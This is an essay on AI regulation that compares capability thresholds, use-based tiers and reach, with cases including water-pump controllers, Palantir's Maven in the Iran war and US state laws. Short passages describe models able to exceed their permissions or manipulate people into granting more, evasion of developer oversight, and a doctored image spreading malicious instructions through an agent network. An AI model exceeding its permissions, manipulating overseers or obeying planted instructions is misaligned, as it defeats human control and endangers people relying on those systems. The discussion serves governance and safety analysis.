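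Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models' cryptographic abilities, and OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its Critical threshold just before the release. But companies have a reason to test for hacking skill, because they can sell it to defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) also describes both companies as trying to reassure governments while they prepared to sell shares. No customer wants a model that is good at evading its developer's oversight, so companies probably have a stronger incentive not to test for that ability.

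One remedy is to require testing on grounds unrelated to the results, such as compute or, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, a company's spending. Another option is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to pass set levels of loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit based on loss alone could miss important abilities.

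A law could also presume that an untested model is dangerous. In the example, not testing would then cost the company at least $200 million, and testing would save it about $138 million. But the company would want the test to find nothing and could choose easy tasks or stop early, so someone else would have to set or run the tests.

Kwon and Casper stress that companies can keep changing internal models without the fixed versions that a public release requires, so a single test soon goes out of date. Regular tests would help, and a company could also repeat them whenever it gave a model important new permissions, such as starting training runs by itself.

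Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's experience in October suggests that evaluators with such access can learn things the public does not. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. That is a fair reason to withhold details from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator bound to secrecy. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

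## Critical infrastructure and military use

Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models are dangerous mainly because of what they can do. A much weaker system can also do great harm if people connect it to something dangerous, such as a water plant's pumps or a list of military targets. Critics of capability categories see this as a reason to classify AI by where and how people use it.

### The argument from context

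The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that safety depends largely on the setting. With a few exceptions, such as models that produce child sexual abuse material, they think nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying where people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may mention only an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the model is never given, so a developer could reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. The same problem arises with biological weapons, because most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside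 the model, as email scanners are.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to other failures. But the setting matters for accidents too. A wrong answer about water pressure is harmless in a homework exercise but could burst a water main if it is used to control a pump.

Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop report treats capabilities as sources of risk, add that a capability test can show that an ability exists, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. They also describe a framework in which both competence and incompetence create hazards. Capability thresholds cover only competence, whereas a pump controller is most dangerous when it performs poorly.

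*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares large pickup trucks that careful drivers take down a narrow street at 10 mph with small cars that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The small cars are more dangerous, even though the trucks are more powerful. Frazier and Reddie would keep training compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and otherwise look at a model's training data and intended use.

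According to this argument, a weak system can cause a catastrophe, and a strong model in a harmless setting may never cause one. Few defenders of capability categories would dispute this, since they only need a rule that finds most of the danger. The weak system is the bigger problem for them, because a capability category gives nobody a reason to examine it.

### Permissions and surroundings

Stix and colleagues describe the setting more precisely by distinguishing the deployment context, meaning the intended use and environment, from the system's affordances and permissions. Affordances are the ways the system can affect the world, and permissions are what people authorise it to do with them. In a waterworks, the pumps and valves a controller can operate are affordances, and the right to open a valve without asking anyone is a permission. They advise giving a system only the permissions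 it needs for its task, a rule security engineers call least privilege.

An invented example shows how much permissions can matter. A controller adjusts a town's pumps once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and one adjustment in a million is dangerous. A separate safety cut-off blocks dangerous adjustments but fails one time in 1,000. The table gives the average time between accidents for this controller and a better one, each with and without permission to override the cut-off.

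| | May not override the cut-off | May override the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| **One dangerous adjustment in a million** | 1,900 years | 2 years |
| **One in ten million** | 19,000 years | 19 years |

The better controller with permission to override is 100 times more dangerous than the worse controller without that permission. A test of the two models alone would wrongly rank the worse controller as more dangerous.

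Engineers have made calculations like these for decades. Jackson and colleagues trace them to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which divided a nuclear accident into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. They think the method suits language models poorly, because such models can fail in ways that nobody specified in advance. It suits a pump controller better, since the controller has few inputs and few possible actions. But the figures in the table depend on the controller and the cut-off failing independently. If both relied on the same faulty pressure sensor, accidents could be far more frequent.

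### A small controller and the two kinds of test

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI, whatever the size of the model, that is intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example.

The recital describes these safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". An alarm that monitors the pressure fits this description, but the controller that sets the pressure fits it poorly because the waterworks may be unable to run without it. The Act's definition is broader and includes a component whose failure would endanger health or safety. Since recitals only help courts interpret the articles, the controller probably counts as high-risk, though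 its manufacturer could cite the recital to argue that it doesn't.

Under South Korea's law, it doesn't matter whether the controller is a safety component, because the law's fields include energy supply and, in CSET's translation, the "production processes of drinking water". The controller must still be able to affect life or safety significantly, which is easy to show if it could contaminate a town's water supply. A controller at a sewage works or flood barrier might fall outside the water field, since neither produces drinking water.

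The controller falls far below capability thresholds. Suppose it has one million parameters and learned from one billion sensor readings. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, less than a billionth of the EU's threshold for the most capable models. A threshold low enough to include it would also include models that students train for homework. Direct tests of capability would do no better. None of OpenAI's thresholds concerns the ability to run a pump, and a threshold for running pumps well would flag the safest controllers.

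Neither the EU's infrastructure entry nor South Korea's list of ten fields mentions chemical plants, where a failed controller could release poisonous gas over a city. The EU might still cover the controller as part of a regulated product. If not, the European Commission and the Korean government could probably use their existing powers to add chemical plants to the lists.

### Whether the duties would prevent a large failure

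The duties in the EU's AI Act address many of the ordinary ways a controller could fail. The controller's provider must assess foreseeable risks, test the controller's accuracy, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also make it resilient to faults, which the Act says may be done through backup or fail-safe plans. A separate cut-off would be one such measure, and the example above suggests that it could do more good than a much better model. But the Act does not require a cut-off in every case, and for infrastructure the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without review by an outside body.

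Unusual conditions are harder to prepare for. Frazier and Reddie discuss distribution shift, in which a model becomes unreliable because conditions differ from those in its training data. A controller trained on ten normal summers may behave strangely in the worst drought in a century, when the town most needs it to work. Human oversight may not help much, because a person who has watched thousands of correct adjustments is likely to stop checking them.

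A failure can also spread to other systems. If the water pressure drops, a hospital may have to close its operating theatres, and a power station may lose its cooling. The controller's manufacturer probably knows little about either site. Stix and colleagues want someone to assess before deployment whether failures could cascade, using threat modelling and adversarial tests that cover the connected systems. The AI Act's duties mostly concern the high-risk system itself, so the spread of a failure falls largely under the EU's separate laws on the resilience of essential services.

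The Act also requires the provider to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. Such a report could protect other towns that use the same controller, but not the first town affected. South Korea's maximum fine is very small compared with the harm a poisoned water supply would cause.

The duties would probably make a disaster less likely to start in the controller, but they would do much less to limit one that had already started. They will have no effect in the EU before December 2027.

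### Maven in the war on Iran

Military targeting is a more severe example, because the system's purpose is to help people decide what to destroy. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and plan strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said that in Iran Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also identified the unit best placed to hit a target and generated options for the attack, including which munitions to use.

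Anthropic's Claude was one part of this system. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that language models such as Claude scanned and summarised documents for it. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Both militaries used Maven, according to five people cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, although officers had probably selected many of them long before the war.

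The Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the city of Minab was one of the places hit that day. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, an American television station.

### What is known about the cause

The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by 26 November, so almost everything known about the cause comes from press reports citing unnamed officials. The reports mostly agree that American forces hit the school using outdated intelligence. The school stood on or beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to reports summarised in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, an American database still listed the building as military years after it had become a school, and Maven used the label without verification.

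The reports disagree about how much the software mattered. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target lists, since an internet search could have revealed the school and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But in September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had named overreliance on Maven as a contributing cause, along with faulty intelligence and old images. The headline of a French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, goes well beyond that finding by blaming Palantir's AI for the strike.

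The September account probably deserves more weight because the sources quoted in March spoke before the investigation had finished, but it is still a press report about an unpublished document. The two accounts could both be true. Analysts could have left a wrong label in the database, and officers could then have trusted it too readily because the system was usually right.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). That could be true in a narrow sense even if the investigators are right, since software that faithfully displays a wrong label is working as designed. Without the findings, outsiders cannot judge whether Maven should have been designed to warn officers that the label was old.

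The findings reached US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was because the findings needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In late June, President Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July.

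### How each basis would classify Maven

In targeting, a system's capability is a poor guide to its danger. If press reports are right that the strike relied on old intelligence, a more capable system might have saved the school by comparing recent images with older ones or by searching the web. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 figures of about 60 per cent accuracy for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven has probably improved since then, but the figures show that a military can adopt a targeting system while it is still worse than people at part of the job.

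Better AI would not necessarily make war safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced it, though other changes in the conflict could account for that. Officers may also use a faster system to hit more targets, which can cancel out the benefit of making fewer mistakes per target.

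A use-case tier would also still apply after a change of model. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar has a commercial reason to say so. But if he is right, the targeting continued much as before with a different model, so duties attached to targeting would still have applied after the switch, while duties attached to Claude would not.

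A law based on use could easily put targeting in its highest tier short of a ban, because mistakes can kill many people and are irreversible. The duties the law imposed would matter more than the tier. People already reviewed the targets in Iran, so requiring only human approval might have changed nothing. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. A more useful duty would require officers to confirm how old the intelligence is, and would block the strike if nobody had checked it recently.

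*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) argues for duties that apply after a mistake. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March, which gives it long-term status, but no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would have come too late for the children in Minab, but it might have protected people elsewhere, since Hudson says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

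### Why the laws leave defence out

The EU and South Korea could not have regulated an American operation in Iran, and their laws would not apply to a similar system in their own armed forces either. The EU Act excludes military, defence and national security systems, whether a public body or a private company operates them. If such a system also has a civilian use, the Act applies to that use.

Recital 24 explains that member states are responsible for national security, and that international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The point about lethal force is reasonable, since the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and require attackers to verify their targets. But those laws specify little about how to test targeting software or how recent its data must be, and a product law can supply that kind of detail.

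The military exclusion does not follow from sorting by use, since legislators who listed border control and exam marking could also have listed targeting. California's SB 53 sorts on a different basis and has a comparable gap, because it leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. Brazil's bill would ban autonomous weapons but exempts systems solely for national defence.

South Korea may fill its gap with a separate law. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reported that the National AI Strategy Committee adopted the legislative plan of 6 November after a surge in bills that mentioned AI. Members of the National Assembly had introduced 477 in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. For defence and national security, the government will consider a separate law first. The committee does not appear to have announced what such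 a law would require or how it would classify military systems.

### Why capability still matters for the gravest harms

Defenders of capability categories can reply that the place where a weak system is used also limits the damage it can do. A pump controller can harm only the people who depend on its waterworks, though in a large city that might mean thousands of deaths. A model that can guide someone through making a contagious pathogen could help start an epidemic that spreads across continents, and a system almost has to be highly capable to cause harm on that scale.

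Low capability limits the harm most systems can do, with at least one serious exception: systems that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. The system was primitive by today's standards, but its warnings informed decisions that could have led to a nuclear war.

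Rules based on where a model is used also require knowing where it is used. Anyone can move an open-weight model from a recipe service to a weapons project, and a tier for critical uses restrains only those who comply with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. Measures that must take effect before the weights are released belong in the model.

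Strong models can also change their surroundings. The pump controller stays within its permissions because it cannot do anything else. A model as good at hacking as Astra may be able to exceed its permissions. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might also manipulate people into granting them more. For a model with such abilities, the table column in which the controller may not override the cut-off describes what the operators intend, but may not describe what the model can do. A waterworks that used such a model would need a cut-off that no software can reach.

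## Harm that builds up across many systems

Use-case tiers and capability categories both assess one system or model at a time, so they can miss a large harm that comes from many systems failing together, from agents combining their abilities, or from small changes that add up over years. For example, a cut-off that no software can reach protects one waterworks, but if a hundred towns buy the same controller, they could all lose their water on the same day. Testing one controller would not reveal that risk.

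### When many firms depend on one model

Suppose each controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the controllers fail independently, one of the hundred towns loses its supply about every ten days, and its neighbours can send water tankers. The chance that ten or more towns fail on the same day is far below one in a trillion. If all the controllers rely on one model and fail whenever it does, every town loses its water at once, about once every three years on average, and no neighbour can send tankers. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases.

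The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models already underpin applications in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. Buying from a different company may not help much, because separately developed models may share weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) raises a similar worry that models distilled from larger ones may inherit their exploitable flaws.

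In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 invented trading situations to measure how alike the models behave. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models. Having the same developer made no significant difference. But all 21 pairs came from the same seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

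The effect on a whole market follows from a standard formula for the variance of an average:

**Variance = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²**

Here N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's leftover behaviour, and ρ is the average correlation between traders. Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With 100 traders, the variance would be about 0.0101, nearly 50 times the variance for 100 independent traders.

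This need not do harm. In a simulated market, AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. The result reversed when Ross and colleagues gave every AI trader the same commentary, which described the displayed value as 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market of only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that in a market of only random traders. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the effect may come from the models following that instruction rather than from shared misjudgement.

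In the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, trading algorithms that followed similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Prices mostly recovered the same day, so the crash was not a catastrophe in the sense of mass death or lasting damage, but a similar failure in hospitals or water supply could be.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes the best-developed case for doubt and mostly discusses hiring. If every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, the runner-up at the first firm can still get the job at the second, because the winner is no longer available. The number of jobs stays the same, so the same number of people end up without one. A single algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find and correct.

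The point about correction also applies to waterworks, because one repair could protect all hundred towns, but the argument about jobs does not, because no fixed number of towns has to lose its supply. It is also unclear how deeply firms depend on a particular model. Palantir says the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's AI in Maven without any operational impact. But a planned replacement is much easier than finding another supplier on the day a model fails.

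### Agents that can do together what none can do alone

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general ability might first appear in a network of limited agents instead of in one model. In its example of a financial report, one agent divides up the work, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to find trends. None of them could write the report alone. Agents could divide up a cyberattack in the same way, and each could still pass a test for dangerous abilities.

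A network could also gain such an ability suddenly if someone introduced better software for assigning tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, in which better routing or clearer communication can push a group into system-wide coordination without changing the individual agents. Tests of individual agents would therefore not detect this change.

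Interaction between AI systems can spread faults as well as abilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a single doctored image spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million agents as they communicated. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million.

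Small errors can build up too. In a test by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and then answered factual questions from each new version. Its accuracy fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. That is an average loss of roughly 6 per cent per rewrite, which might look tolerable in a test of only one. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably lose less.

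The law can already handle some of these cases. When one company assembles the agents for a listed purpose, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat the combination as one system. A network that forms when agents from different firms start buying services from each other is harder to handle, because it has no provider and no stated purpose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that keep working together. Whoever does this would need to see transactions between many companies.

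The main reason for doubt is that such networks have been rare. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues found that most existing groups of advanced agents worked in tightly controlled settings, such as automated warehouses, and Tomašev and colleagues write about large future networks. Single models have also become much stronger since then. OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking without help from a network, which makes it less likely that the most dangerous abilities will appear in networks first. Networks may still matter to people who lack access to the strongest models and try to compensate by combining several weaker ones.

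### Gradual loss of human influence

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how smaller disruptions could weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover, whereas most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a single decisive event. Harm from greenhouse gases builds up in a similar way, since each emission seems minor. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and job losses make one another worse. The scenario shows how these harms could combine but does not estimate how likely that is.

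*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific mechanism. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can run without people's work. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour. Governments need workers who pay taxes, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI does this work instead, institutions have less reason to look after the public.

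Competition makes it hard to resist replacing people with AI, because a company or country that keeps people in every decision may fall behind one that does not. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humanity permanently unable to command resources or influence events, even if no AI system tries to seize power. During this process, a small group that controlled automated police and armies could hold power with much less cooperation from everyone else.

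States that live on oil revenue are their closest real example. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes can pay off the elite and the army, and its citizens tend to participate less in politics. The comparison has limits. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, although it had strong institutions before it found oil.

A use-case tier might cover some of the systems involved, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who receives benefits. But the harm can build up even when all of them work properly. Requiring systems to be accurate and reliable could even speed this up by giving employers more reason to replace people with them.

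Some early evidence suggests that employment is changing, though it is hard to interpret. Qiao and colleagues cite research by the Bank of Korea, which found that the number of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 in work fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how firms hire. Even if AI caused the whole decline, that would not show that people had lost political influence.

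One objection is that people would notice the harm and use one institution to correct another, for example by taxing AI profits and sharing the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem, since citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Such dependence is a real drawback, but it does not show that the remedy would fail, because voters could demand legal rights to the income, or shares in the companies, while they still had the power to get them. The mechanism of harm is plausible, but nobody knows how fast it would work or how much human labour AI would have to replace first.

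### Reach in EU law

The EU AI Act already partly covers spread and dependence. Its definition of systemic risk names a model's reach as one possible source of a significant impact on the EU market, but the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities. An older model on which hundreds of hospitals rely might not meet that requirement.

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it may consider the number of users, which measures the model's reach. On Hacker and colleagues' reading, though, user numbers cannot replace the link to advanced capabilities. They are also a crude measure because they don't reflect what the model is used for. A model would meet the Act's threshold for business users if ten thousand firms used it to draft newsletters, but not if 400 hospitals used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

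The Code of Practice asks companies to consider whether effects compound or are hard to reverse, but correlated failure is not among its four named risks. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, so they could include correlated failure, though the Code gives them less guidance on how to do so.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, relies on reach much more directly. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to elections, fundamental rights and public health, however simple its technology. Hacker and colleagues think this captures systemic risk better than the AI Act does. But the Digital Services Act covers an AI model only as part of such a service, so a model used only in hospitals' internal systems would not be covered.

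### What financial regulators do

In finance, systemic risk traditionally means the risk that one failure will spread through the links between institutions. Carey points out that the AI Act uses the term more broadly, to include a model's effects on society. Hacker and colleagues criticize the Act for locating systemic risk in the properties of single models, when decades of finance research have located it in interactions.

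Banking regulators have turned that research into a test. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, scores the largest ones on five equally weighted factors: size, links to other institutions, how easily others could replace their services, complexity, and activity across borders. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital equal to 1 to 3.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. This makes failure less likely, and other rules require plans for closing a failed bank without causing others to fail.

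Financial regulators also look at suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they can designate a technology company as critical. They consider how a failure of its service would affect financial stability, whether banks use it for important functions, and how easily those banks could switch to another supplier. They can then inspect the company and recommend changes. A company that hosts an AI model for many banks could probably qualify. According to Qiao and colleagues, the Financial Stability Board, an international body, found in 2025 that a few suppliers dominate the chips, cloud services and trained models behind generative AI, and that alternatives are limited.

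Apart from capital, which would not keep a water controller running, these tools would suit AI fairly well. A regulator could require a critical model's provider to introduce updates gradually, and require waterworks and hospitals to practise working without the model. The practice might matter more, because it would help no matter what caused the failure.

### Whether reach is a third basis

Reach, meaning how widely a system is deployed, is a separate basis of classification because it can change while use and capability stay the same. Suppose a model sorts emergency patients for ten hospitals in January and 400 in December. Its use-case tier and capability category don't change, but a failure in December could overwhelm a whole country's emergency care.

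However, reach works poorly without information about use. A recipe assistant might have 50 million users, but they could cook without it. Financial regulators handle this by asking what a service is for and whether users could replace it. An AI law could do the same by counting only users who depend on a model for critical work. The test would then take use into account, but it would still cover all of a model's users together, unlike a use-case tier.

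A reach test can also miss widespread harm if regulators apply it to each model separately. Ten companies might each supply a tenth of the country's hospitals and stay below the threshold, although their models would all make the same mistake. Ross and colleagues propose audits of how similarly groups of models behave. These audits would have to cover competing companies, so a regulator would be better placed to run them than any one provider.

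Classifying systems by reach helps with networks of agents only where many of the agents share a model or a service that connects them. Otherwise, each agent may have few users, and the network has no owner who could be given a legal duty.

Gradual loss of human influence fits a classification of products least well, because thousands of systems with modest reach could cause it together. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. These figures describe a whole society, so if they became alarming, governments would probably have to respond through tax, ownership and election law instead of moving any one system into a higher risk class.

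## Using both bases in one law

A law can classify AI by both use and capability, as the EU's and South Korea's do. The same two tests can catch most of the dangerous systems or none of them, depending on how legislators combine the tests.

### Ways to join the tests

The EU and South Korea apply the two tests separately. Each test leads to its own duties, and a product that meets both is subject to both sets. The European Commission gives the example of an AI agent that may be a high-risk system because of its purpose, while its underlying model may pose systemic risk, partly because of how autonomously the model works or how it uses tools.

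Legislators could instead create a single class for systems that meet either test. Toh and Jain propose a similar scheme, which rates a system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates, so a developer cannot move a powerful model into a lower tier by offering it for education.

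A much narrower class would include only systems that meet both tests. It would cover a leading model that runs part of a power grid, but not a small model doing the same job.

Who may use a model, and for what purpose, can also depend on its capability. In Toh and Jain's scheme, anyone could download small models for learning. Researchers and businesses would generally have to identify themselves to use stronger ones, and their use would be recorded. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest models, and nobody could download the weights. Anthropic did something similar when it restricted Mythos to selected organisations.

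Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies link the two bases more loosely. Each body would grade its uses of AI by the kind of risk, the sensitivity of the field and whether mistakes are reversible. It would also monitor what models can do and automatically apply stricter controls if a specified ability appeared. Xavier has not tested the framework, but it addresses a weakness of use-case tiers, which stay the same when a supplier replaces a weak model with a strong one.

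### Six systems under each rule

Suppose a law lists recruitment and electricity supply as high-risk uses, and measures capability by training compute. The law applies to a model as soon as its developer finishes training it, even if the developer never puts it on the market. The six systems below are invented. The provider of the public chatbot has excluded every listed use, and many different firms run the trading agents.

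| System | Listed use? | Above the compute threshold? | Could cause a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak CV sorter | Yes | No | No |
| Weak grid controller | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong public chatbot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong model used only inside its developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large translation model with no dangerous abilities | No | Yes | No |
| Network of small trading agents | No | No | Yes |

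| Rule | Dangerous systems caught, out of four | Needless catches |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use alone | 1 (grid controller) | 1 (CV sorter) |
| Capability alone | 2 (chatbot, internal model) | 1 (translation model) |
| Either test | 3 (grid controller, chatbot, internal model) | 2 (CV sorter, translation model) |
| Both tests | 0 | 0 |

"Needless" here means only that the system could not cause a catastrophe. Legislators still have good reason to list the CV sorter, because a biased one can shut people out of work. Listing the translation model, however, is a mistake caused by using compute as a stand-in for capability. If its developer could rebut the presumption, as in the EU, the either-test rule would still catch three dangerous systems, and the CV sorter would be the only needless catch.

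Separate tracks cover the same five systems as the either-test rule, but with duties that fit them better. If all five were in a single class with one set of duties, the maker of the CV sorter might have to test whether the sorter could help with a pathogen.

A rule that requires a system to meet both tests covers nothing in the example, because no system there is both strong and in a listed use. Such a rule makes more sense as an extra tier added to another rule. A law could, for instance, require an outside assessment before an operator uses a leading model to control a power grid.

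None of these rules covers the trading agents. Toh and Jain's scheme probably would, because it treats financial market operations as a high-consequence field, along with infrastructure control. But that coverage would come from its longer list of fields, not from how it combines the tests. Its top tier mainly controls who may have a system, which does little to stop agents from all selling at the same moment. That tier would also take the strong chatbot away from most of the public, a serious loss if better safeguards could make the chatbot safe enough.

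The count gives every system equal weight, although a country may have thousands of CV-sorting tools and only a handful of leading models. If compliance cost $20,000 for each of 5,000 CV-sorting tools, the total would be $100 million. None of that spending would make a catastrophe less likely, so the gains in fairer hiring would have to be worth the full amount.

### Texas's HB 1709 and trivial decisions

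Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to argue that rules on use can spread to millions of harmless decisions. The bill, introduced in December 2024, covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions that materially affect people's access to things such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Companies that used such AI would have had to assess its impact every year.

On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. An employer that used a language model to help write the job description might have needed one too.

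The bill supports this reading only in part. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as introduced, a factor was substantial only if it was likely to change the outcome and weighed more than any other factor. The platform's algorithm could meet that test if choosing who sees an advertisement counts as a decision about access to a job. Covering it would not be absurd, since the EU deliberately lists targeted job advertisements. The job description is a weaker example, because its wording seldom determines whether a particular person gets the job. The bill also exempted small businesses, such as the employer Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine.

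The bill's list of exclusions is better evidence for their complaint. The bill excluded calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and similar tools unless they made such a decision or were a substantial factor in one. A tool that did neither was already outside the bill, so the exclusion achieved almost nothing. A cautious company would still have had to check how its staff used each tool.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that having to check whether the law covers a use would lead companies to leave decisions about AI to senior managers. That would slow the experiments by ordinary staff through which new technologies usually spread. This could hold back even harmless uses that the law turned out not to cover.

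HB 1709 never became law. According to Digital Policy Alert, HB 149 superseded it in March 2025. Texas adopted HB 149 in June, and AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado went further and passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments. It retains duties to inform people and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

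The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions in seven fields: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services. It excludes advertising, search and routine matters such as scheduling, so an employer that advertises a job on social media has nothing to assess or disclose.

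Colorado's law can still cover AI that plays a minor part in a decision. Suppose an employer bases hiring 30 per cent on an AI score, 50 per cent on an interview and 20 per cent on references. HB 1709 would not have covered the score, because the interview counts for more. Colorado's law covers the score if it affects who gets the job, because a 30 per cent weight is clearly more than trivial.

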